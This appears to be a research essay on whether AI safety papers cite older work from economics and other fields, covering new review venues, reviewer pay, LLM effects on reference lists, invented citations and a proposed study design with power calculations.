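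Editors will also accept suggestions from authors and let researchers nominate themselves. These methods are less likely to fill a gap in economics, because an author who doesn't know the older literature won't know which economist to suggest, and an economist who has never heard of the journal won't volunteer. ILIAD's organisers had a similar problem in 2025, when a researcher asked about submitting a paper that drew on game theory. They welcomed the idea but said they might need the author's help to find qualified reviewers.

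#### Scope

The Alignment Journal publishes mainly theoretical and conceptual work. Its list of especially welcome topics includes statistics and, from economics, game theory, social choice theory and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good result). Control theory and evolutionary computation are not on the list, although it includes "dynamical systems", which is close to control, and the editors say they are open to other topics.

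Several of the people involved know the relevant literature. Among the senior editors, Tim Rudner is an assistant professor of statistical sciences, Benjamin Van Roy is a professor of electrical engineering and of management science, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the bridging paper on incomplete contracts. Vince Conitzer, an adviser, works on game theory and mechanism design.

The journal could publish bridging papers itself. It accepts "insightful translational and synthesis work" even when the results are not strictly new, though editors will reject surveys that lack deep synthesis. If it published a good paper on the economics of incentives, it would be hard to tell whether the paper or the journal's reviewers caused later citations of economists.

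Much safety research falls outside the journal's scope. Editors will decline benchmark papers without review, as well as interpretability papers that make no formal claim and papers on attacks or defences that don't engage with theory. Interpretability and red-teaming made up more than half of the safety papers in Silva's count, so the journal may have little effect on many of the authors whose reference lists critics complain about.

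#### Pay

The organisers expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. One proposed formula starts with $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for every week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract earns another $300. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

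Looking for older work in an unfamiliar field takes time, so the bonus for speed could discourage reviewers from doing it. The higher rate for excellent reviews could encourage it, but only if editors reward reviewers for finding such work. An editor who doesn't know the older work may not realise how useful a comment pointing to it is.

A trial at a medical journal, described in the Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board*, suggests that paying reviewers increases the number of reviews more than their quality. Half of the reviewers offered cash completed a review, compared with 42% of those not offered it. The median time to finish was 11 days with the offer and 12 without, and editors gave both groups' reviews a median score of 75 out of 100.

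That result may understate what pay could do for the Alignment journal. Medical researchers have professional reasons to review for a journal in their own specialty, but an economist has few reasons to review a paper on reward hacking, so $1,000 might make more difference to the economist. The organisers plan to treat payment as an experiment and change or drop it if it works badly.

#### Status and a possible test

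In early September 2026, the journal was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It was only beginning to review papers, so it can't have caused any earlier change in citations.

Once the venue publishes some papers, researchers could test its effect fairly directly. Authors must post a preprint before they submit, so anyone could compare the preprint's references with those in the published article. Stephen did something similar with 40 social science papers. If the published articles cited older economics work that the preprints didn't, that would suggest authors added it during review.

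The comparison would still not show who found the older work. Authors might have found it themselves while they waited, and the review discussion will be confidential. The organisers have promised to publish some data from the review process, so they could report how many of the added works reviewers had suggested, provided they record this from the start.

### Rival explanations

New researchers entering the field are a better-supported explanation for at least some citations of older work than surveys or new review venues are. Most researchers who cited the older work on reachability already worked in control engineering, so they didn't need a survey to learn about it or a reviewer to ask for it.

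A new venue may also increase citations of other fields by bringing in new researchers. One of the Alignment journal's aims is to draw people from neighbouring fields into alignment research. For example, an economist might review a paper there and later write one that cites economics.

Growth of the field can explain a rise in the *number* of citations to an older work, but it is a poor explanation for a rise in the *share* of references that are older, because growth tends to lower that share. A survey could therefore have had a real effect even while the share of older references across the field kept falling.

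AI tools are harder to rule out as a cause because they spread at about the same time. Ji and colleagues posted their survey less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so either the survey or AI tools could explain a rise in citations after 2023. The Alignment journal plans to let authors and reviewers use LLMs freely and may give them a report from a specialised AI reviewing service.

AAAI, a major AI conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. In a survey afterwards, respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, where knowledge of older work matters most, though newer models may do better.

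Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | Where a rise in citations should appear |
|---|---|
| Bridging survey | In works the survey names, more than in similar works it doesn't |
| New venue | Between the preprint and the published version of papers reviewed there |
| New entrants | In papers by people who had already published in the source field |
| Field growth | In total citations, but not in the share of safety papers citing the work |
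| AI tools | In papers whose authors used them, whether or not a survey names the works |

The patterns can overlap. For example, an author may use an AI tool during review, and the tool may recommend works it found in a survey.

Other venues opened at about the same time as ILIAD's, which makes it harder to attribute a change in citations to any one of them. AAAI (2025) published a separate 586-page issue of papers on AI alignment in April 2025. IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI, published conference papers in July 2026. A study that compared only the years before and after ODYSSEY could not separate its effects from any effects of these venues.

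ODYSSEY's small size is another reason to doubt that it changed the field as a whole. Its organisers expected about 25 submissions. If they had accepted them all and reviewers had persuaded authors to add two older works from the source fields to each paper, that would have added 50 references. Assuming 40 references per paper, those 50 would be about 0.1% of all references in the 1,282 safety papers Silva counted for 2025. They would be about 5% of the references in the 25 ODYSSEY papers, so an effect would be easier to detect there.

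## How AI writing tools change reference lists

Many authors now use LLMs to find and summarise earlier work, so safety papers could have begun citing older work more often since about 2023 without their authors reading more of it. The two main studies of how LLMs affect references seem to conflict. In one, scientists who started using LLMs went on to cite slightly newer work. In the other, LLMs asked to fill gaps in papers chose older work than the human authors had. Neither study covered safety papers specifically.

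### Authors before and after they began using LLMs

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law) between January 2018 and June 2024.

Nobody had recorded which authors used LLMs, so the researchers inferred it from word choice. They counted the words in abstracts from before ChatGPT, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. They then compared each later abstract with both sets of counts to estimate what fraction of its sentences an LLM had altered. They treated a paper as LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

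Kusumegi and colleagues treated the date of an author's first LLM-assisted paper as the date the author adopted LLMs. They compared how adopters' references changed after that date with how the references of authors with no LLM-assisted papers changed after a randomly assigned date. For example, if the median reference age fell from 8 years to 7.5 for adopters and from 8 to 7.9 for other authors, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.4 years.

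| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books cited | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Median reference age | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years |
| Citations received by the cited works | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

The median age of adopters' references can fall even if they cite just as many old works as before, or more. An author who adds six papers from last year and one economics book from 1975 will probably lower the median while citing one more older work.

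The evidence for the increase in books is weaker than it looks. In a separate check, LLM-assisted arXiv papers cited about 8% more books than other papers from the same month and field. When the researchers compared papers with the same first author or the same last author, the difference fell to between 2% and 4% and was no longer statistically significant. A real increase would be interesting because some of the classics in the source fields are books, such as Kish's on surveys.

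The difference in age shrank too, from 1.65 years to about half a year, though it remained significant. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from differences between authors who use LLMs and those who don't. The word counts also can't show what an author used an LLM for. Someone who had ChatGPT polish the abstract but chose every reference by hand would count as an adopter, and so would all the co-authors.

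Kusumegi and colleagues also had data on what people opened on arXiv. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate compared with visitors from Google, and the works they opened were about two months newer. Opening a work is better evidence of reading it than citing it is, but arXiv has few older works on economics or control theory.

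The study's biggest weakness for this question is that it left out arXiv's main AI categories, including machine learning and language processing. The researchers excluded them because the rapid growth of AI research could have distorted their results on how much authors write. This removed about 340,000 preprints, probably including most of the safety papers. The data also end before tools that search the literature and write long reports became common.

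### What models suggest without searching

*Citing Less Critically* studies NLP, a field much closer to safety research. It took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. It gave six LLMs the sentences on either side, the paper's title, the section heading and the number of works to cite. Each model had to write a replacement sentence citing real papers. The models couldn't search, and all 1,746 papers had appeared after their training data ended.

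Another LLM sorted the human and machine-written sentences by what they did with the cited work. The human authors' choices differed by type:

| Type of citation | Mean reference age | Average citations received |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting (disputes the work or competes with it) | 2.25 years | 322 |
| Supporting (relies on it) | 2.93 years | 583 |
| Mentioning (gives background) | 3.07 years | 670 |

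For contrasting citations, the models chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those humans chose, a bigger gap than for the other citation types. The models generally chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the humans' choices, although two models chose less-cited works than humans did for contrasting citations. The models also criticised less, with contrasting sentences making up 10.7% to 17.2% of their totals, compared with 19% of the human total.

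These older choices were still fairly recent. Adding 3.3 years to the human average of 2.25 gives about 5.5 years, far short of the ten years that count as older work here. Replacing a 2023 paper with one from 2020 does not add work as old as Holmström and Milgrom's to a reference list.

Some of the age gap also arose because the models had never seen the newest papers. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024, the gap for contrasting citations was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger than for the other types, but they did not report the overall gap.

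Many of the suggested works could not be found. The researchers matched 86.7% of the human references to a record in a large database, compared with 81.9% for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 39.5% for the worst, Claude 3.5 Haiku. An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented, so they checked 100 unmatched titles from each of two models:

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with no match | 29.5% | 60.5% |
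| Of these: real work, correct title | 21% | 3% |
| Of these: real work, wrong title | 51% | 24% |
| Of these: invented | 28% | 73% |
| Invented, as a share of all suggestions | About 8% | About 44% |

The results on age and popularity cover only the matched works. All six models have since been superseded. Newer ones would probably invent fewer references, but it is less clear that they would choose differently among real ones. GPT-5.1 wrote roughly as few contrasting sentences with web search as without it, but the researchers did not report the ages of the works it chose when it could search.

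### Why the two studies differ

The studies measured different things, so both results can be right:

| | Kusumegi and colleagues | *Citing Less Critically* |
|---|---|---|
| References examined | Those in finished preprints | Suggestions that no author had checked |
| Compared with | The same authors earlier, and authors with no detected LLM use | The human author's choices in the same papers |
| Could authors or models search? | Yes | No |
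| Fields | Many, but not core AI | NLP |
| Age of cited works | Slightly newer | Older |
| Popularity of cited works | Slightly less cited | Usually more cited |

An author can reject an LLM's suggested references, look for newer work, or use an LLM only for the prose. Finished papers reflect all of these choices.

The effect of a writing tool may also depend on how old a field's references usually are. NLP authors cite very recent work, so a model that suggested five-year-old papers would make their lists older. Papers on partial differential equations had a mean reference age of about 17 years in Nguyen and Eger's data, so the same suggestions would make those lists newer. This is speculative, because a model might well suggest older works to a mathematician.

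Safety papers resemble NLP papers more than they resemble the preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues kept, but safety authors also use search and can reject suggestions. So neither study applies directly to safety, and neither counted references from the source fields. AI tools may have caused any rise in older citations, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

Two other studies suggest that LLM users cite a wider range of work. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, used a text classifier to find LLM-assisted papers among 69,209 articles on health informatics. These papers had more references than other recent ones, on more varied topics. Feng and colleagues warn that a broader list doesn't necessarily show deeper synthesis. The LLM-assisted papers also had more first authors from countries where English isn't the main language,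 so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, looked at works that a paper cites without also citing anything those works cite or anything that cites them. Goodhart would be such a work in a safety paper that cited nothing else on the subject. After authors began using LLMs, their references shifted slightly towards such works, by 0.05 standard deviations on arXiv. Fang and Evans caution that they inferred LLM use from the text and that users may differ from non-users.

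Papers also tend to make less use of isolated citations. Across about 3.2 million papers, authors mentioned a work of this type 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.59 and 1.82 times for the other two types in the study. One mention is enough to use a result properly, but we would also expect only one if the author had added the reference without reading the work.

### Invented references in published papers

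Invented references are the clearest evidence that some authors don't open everything they cite, because the cited works don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles had always been impossible to find because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that 2025 had 146,932 invented references.

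By August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, or about one for every six papers if each paper has 40 references. These invented references were spread thinly across many papers. Their steepest rise began in mid-2024, just as Kusumegi and colleagues' data end.

Audits of particular fields found the same trend:

- In biomedicine, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023. By early 2026 it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).
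- In NLP, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three conferences. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports.
- In machine learning, the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper.

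Invented references should have little direct effect on a count of older work, because a program that looks up each reference in a database would discard most of them. Some would still get through because they combine a real title with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, gives an example with a real title and venue in which every listed author was wrong.

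Real works that authors cite on a model's suggestion without reading them are a bigger problem than invented ones. GPT-5.1 named about 11 real works for every one it invented, and Claude 3.5 Haiku named only about 1.3. If authors had copied such suggestions without checking any, and 0.39% of references on arXiv were invented, another 0.5% to 4% would be real works that nobody had checked. This is only a rough guess, because authors used many different tools.

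Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that models had also chosen real references. In papers with invented references, even the real ones favoured more productive and more highly cited researchers than the references in similar papers did. Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that LLM adopters cited slightly less popular work. One likely reason for the difference is that authors who cite invented references probably used an LLM to find sources, while those with LLM-assisted abstracts may have used one only for wording.

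Better tools won't necessarily solve the problem. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references. They retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation. But they can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, which is harder to detect than an invented reference.

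### A famous paper that nobody opened

Suppose someone writing about reward hacking asks an LLM for a source on measures that stop working once they become targets. The LLM suggests Goodhart's 1975 paper, which is real, relevant and famous, and the author cites it without opening it. The safety paper now cites older economics, but its argument hasn't changed.

LLMs seem especially likely to suggest famous works. In one test of GPT-4o, about 90% of the real works it suggested were among the 10% most cited in their field, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

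A few references suggested by LLMs could change the count a lot, because safety papers may cite so little older economics. In an invented example, 1,000 safety papers have 40 references each. In 20 of them, the authors have read and used three older works of economics. In another 100, the authors replace one reference with a famous economics paper that an LLM suggested and that they haven't read.

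| | Without the LLM's suggestions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite older economics | 20 | 120 |
| References to older economics | 60 | 160 |
| Share of all references | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| Papers whose authors used the older work | 20 | 20 |

AI writing tools could cause a sixfold rise in the number of papers citing older economics without any more authors engaging with it. In that case, most of the additional citations would probably go to a few famous works. A rise spread over many lesser-known works would be harder to attribute to these tools, though a model that can search might find those works too.

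Long before LLMs existed, people cited works they hadn't read, and an LLM's suggestion can lead an author to read a work. If an author read Holmström and Milgrom's article because an LLM suggested it, and weakened the reward as a result, they would have engaged with it fully. The entry in their reference list would still look the same as one that nobody had checked.

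## What counting cannot show, and a study that could answer the question

Counting references to older work requires complete reference lists with correct dates, and the big citation databases don't reliably provide either. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by taking the references from the papers themselves. A few hundred papers would be enough to detect a large change.

### Missing posts, books and dates

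Citation databases depend on formal reference lists, which many forum posts lack. According to *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure* (2026), Rogue Scholar, a service that adds blog posts to scholarly databases, looks for a formatted reference list or, if there is none, for links under the heading "References". It would miss a link to Goodhart's article in the middle of a paragraph. Google Scholar lists some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, but users discussing this in *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts* noticed wrong titles and couldn't tell how it chose the posts.

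Following citations to find safety papers still misses some. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that began with about 350. Its creator collected every paper that cited at least three of those, then had an LLM pick out the ones about safety. The creator warns that blog posts and other work not on arXiv are underrepresented. Readers found that the database had nothing from the online journal Distill and lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish.

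*IdeaTaste* (2026), which also needed a large collection of AI papers, reports that every index lagged in covering recent preprints and that some papers had no usable reference list. The records that still lacked abstracts were for older works behind paywalls. The data were therefore least complete for the newest citing papers and the oldest cited works.

OpenAlex, the database behind *Citation Amnesia*, keeps a reference only if it also has a record of the cited work. In their paper *OpenAlex*, Borrego and Urbano (2025) describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex listed five. It left out three government sources and a 1978 book by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, even though it had a record of the book.

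Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, checked 60 publications by hand. For the half that were also in the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science, OpenAlex lacked 30% of the references on average. Books made up a fifth of the missing references, and 44% of the works those references cited were themselves in OpenAlex. Records for AI conferences may be better.

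*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) reports a more reassuring result for 16.8 million publications that all three databases cover. OpenAlex had about a fifth fewer references in total, but a similar number once the study counted only references to works that each database indexed. But that comparison left out all cited works from before 1996, so it can't show how well OpenAlex records citations of Kerr, Goodhart, or Holmström and Milgrom.

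Part of the problem comes from the references that publishers deposit with Crossref, which registers DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 698 million of Crossref's 1.8 billion references give no DOI for the cited work. A program then has to match those references by title, author and date, and the date may be wrong.

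Citations of Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes* (1999) show how much a wrong date can change a reference's age. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) both date the book to 2021, while *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* gives 1999. The book's reference age is therefore 4 years in one 2025 paper and 26 in another. The error may come partly from Google Scholar, since *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) found that it merged a book's editions and used the date of the latest one.

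Field labels can also change, as they did when OpenAlex replaced its subject classifier in October 2026. According to OpenAlex's *Topics* page, the new classifier agreed with two AI judges on the broad field of 89.6% of a random sample of works, compared with 44.0% for the old one. The test favoured the new classifier, but agreement also rose on arXiv papers, where authors choose the category, from 75% to 83%. Someone who measured economics' share of references in September and again in November could find a change caused entirely by the new labels. The old labels are still available, so researchers can use one version throughout.

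Old articles are especially hard to label. *bitnet classifier explorer*, which describes a classifier for historical papers, reports that OpenAlex's earlier labels were less accurate for work from 1900 to 2000. Most of its pre-2000 records contained only a title and a journal name. Kerr's article appeared in a management journal, so even a correct label might put it outside economics.

### Ideas too familiar to cite

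Scientists often stop citing the source of an idea once everyone in their field knows it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation* in 1968. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured it by searching the full text of papers for phrases that clearly refer to a particular discovery. They counted a *hidden citation* when a paper used such a phrase but didn't cite the original work.

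They identified 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, the original papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, but the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The chance that a paper mentioning a discovery also cited the original fell by about 20% over 20 years. Around 60% of the papers that mentioned a discovery without citing the original cited another work that cited it, so many hidden citations were probably second-hand.

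Suppose 30% of safety papers mention Goodhart's law in both an earlier and a later period. If half of those papers cite Goodhart in the earlier period and 40% do in the later one, the share of all safety papers that cite Goodhart falls from 15% to 12%. Judging by citations alone, safety researchers would seem to be forgetting Goodhart, even though the same share of papers mentioned his law.

When a paper names Goodhart's law without citing a source, a reasonable explanation is that the idea is too familiar to need a citation. That explanation is much less convincing for a paper on reward hacking that never mentions employee incentives, because nothing in the text suggests that its authors knew the economics. Anyone counting citations should therefore search the text for the names of ideas as well as check the reference list.

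There is also no list of what each paper should have cited. If 5% of a paper's references are to older economics, that may be too few for a paper on reward hacking and more than enough for one on jailbreaks.

### How sorting errors distort a small share

Sorting a large number of references by field requires an automated classifier, and even a fairly accurate one can badly distort a small share. Suppose 3% of references are to work in economics. A classifier that catches 90% of these flags 2.7% of all references. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, that adds another 1.9%, for a measured share of 4.6%. About two in five of the references labeled as economics would actually be from other fields.

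| True share from economics | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 4.6% |
| 6% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 19.6% |

If the true share doubled from 3% to 6%, the reported share would rise by only 57%. This classifier overstates any true share below about 17% and understates any above it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same pattern when LLMs label social media posts.

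A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $p$ is the reported share, $q_1$ is the fraction of economics references that the classifier catches, and $q_0$ is the fraction of other references that it correctly leaves alone. Here that is (0.0464 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03, the true share.

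The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of other references instead of 2%, a reported share of 4.6% would mean a true share of 4.1%. If it wrongly flagged 3%, the true share would be 1.9%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. In a test, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With so few dissimilar pairs, the standard error of the false positive rate is about 1.8 percentage points, far too large for measuring a share of 3%. Reducing that error to 0.25 points would take about 3,100 hand-labelled references from outside economics, or roughly 80 reference lists. The 95% interval for the corrected share would then be about 2.4% to 3.5%, leaving aside other sources of error.

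*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. It also considers an alternative that starts from the hand-labelled share and adjusts it. Suppose 3.2% of a hand-labelled sample is economics, and the classifier reports 4.8% for that sample but 4.6% for all the references. The sample probably contains slightly too much economics, so the simplest version of this method subtracts the 0.2-point difference, giving 3.0%.

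Either method needs a hand-labelled sample that resembles the references being counted. A classifier will probably make more mistakes on old works, whose records often lack abstracts. Researchers should therefore measure its errors separately for older and newer references, and for papers from each period.

### Choosing the works and the papers

A better main measure would be whether a safety paper cites at least one older work that is relevant to its problem. Experts would have to name those works in advance. A program could then search the reference lists for their titles, and people could check the matches, so the main result wouldn't depend on a field classifier.

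The researchers would first choose several safety problems, such as reward hacking, safe exploration and the analysis of test scores. They would describe each one in plain language, without the safety community's vocabulary, and send the descriptions to perhaps three experts from each source field. Each expert would name the works that a newcomer to the problem ought to know and explain what knowing each one might change. Experts could answer that their field had nothing useful to offer. The researchers would keep the works that at least two experts named and publish the list before anyone looked at the safety papers' references.

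The study could compare 2018–2021, before ChatGPT appeared, with 2025–2026. Every work on the list should then date from 2008 or earlier, so that it is at least ten years old throughout both periods. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 article and Altman's book would both qualify.

Next, the researchers would need a fixed rule for deciding which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller published the prompt they used to have a language model give each paper a category, a confidence score and a brief reason. A new study could do the same, using the same model version for both periods, but it should keep the surveys that their prompt excluded.

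The choice of papers can change the answer, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with a second rule for selecting papers. They could include papers that cite at least three well-known safety papers, which is the rule used for the LessWrong database. This would be a poor main rule because it selects papers by their references, which the study is trying to measure. It would also tend to miss papers by newcomers from economics or control theory who cite few safety papers. But if the change were similar under both rules, the choice of papers would be a less likely explanation for it.

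The researchers should sample the same number of papers on each problem in both periods, so that a shift in topics can't create a false trend. Silva found only 34 safety papers from 2020, so the earlier sample would have to include preprints. The researchers should sample forum posts separately and have people record both the links and the works named in the text.

Each safety paper also needs a matching non-safety paper from the same venue and year. The matching paper should address a problem that a source field has also studied, such as online auctions or robot navigation, and experts should name works for that problem in the same way. This comparison would show whether safety researchers neglect older work more than other researchers at the same venues do. It would only partly correct for the effect of growth, because safety research has grown unusually fast.

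### Coding the references

The researchers would take each paper's references from the document itself and record every cited work's field and its age when cited, counted from the year it first appeared. They would also record bridging papers, ideas mentioned by name without a citation, and whether any author had previously published in the source field. An LLM could do much of this if people checked a large enough sample.

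Two coders would then judge each paper's engagement with the older work, without knowing the other's answer. The researchers should report how often the two agreed before any discussion. If 10% of the early papers and 20% of the later ones cited a listed work, a study of the minimum size would include only about 60 such papers, so the coders could read them all. They should also read a sample of the other papers, because some may use a result without citing it.

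### How many papers it would take

To detect a rise from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$, the number of papers needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

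| Share of papers citing a listed work | Papers needed per period |
|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 20% | 199 |
| Rises from 10% to 15% | 686 |
| Rises from 5% to 10% | 435 |
| Rises from 2% to 4% | 1,141 |

A study of 199 papers per period could therefore detect a doubling from 10% to 20% in the share of papers that cite a listed work, but would probably miss a smaller increase. It would also be too small to detect a doubling in engagement. If half of the papers that cited a listed work engaged with it, the share that engaged would rise from 5% to 10%, and detecting that would take 435 papers per period.

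These figures apply only if the papers are independent, but papers from the same research group often share authors and references. If the papers came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the researchers would need 1.4 times as many papers, or 279 instead of 199.

The comparison with non-safety papers needs a larger sample too. Suppose the share rises from 10% to 20% in safety papers but stays at 10% in the others. Detecting the difference between those two changes would take about 338 papers in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,350 in total, even if all the papers were independent.

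### What each result would mean

The researchers should state in advance how they would interpret the main possible results:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Citation and engagement both rise, and by more than in non-safety papers | The habit has improved |
| Both stay low in safety papers and clearly below the rate in non-safety papers | The critics are right about safety research |
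| Both stay equally low in safety and non-safety papers | The neglect is real but not peculiar to safety |
| Citation rises but engagement doesn't | Reference lists have improved more than the use of older work |
| Both rise only in papers by authors from the source fields | The literature has improved, but established safety researchers may not have changed |

Critics could also be right about one source field and wrong about another, so the researchers should report results for each field separately. Those results would be less certain because each would be based on less data.

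Failing to find a significant rise would not prove that nothing had changed. Suppose 20 of 199 early papers cite a listed work and 24 of 199 later ones do. The estimated rise is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. That would be good evidence against a doubling from 10% to 20%, but a rise of 5 points would still be quite possible.
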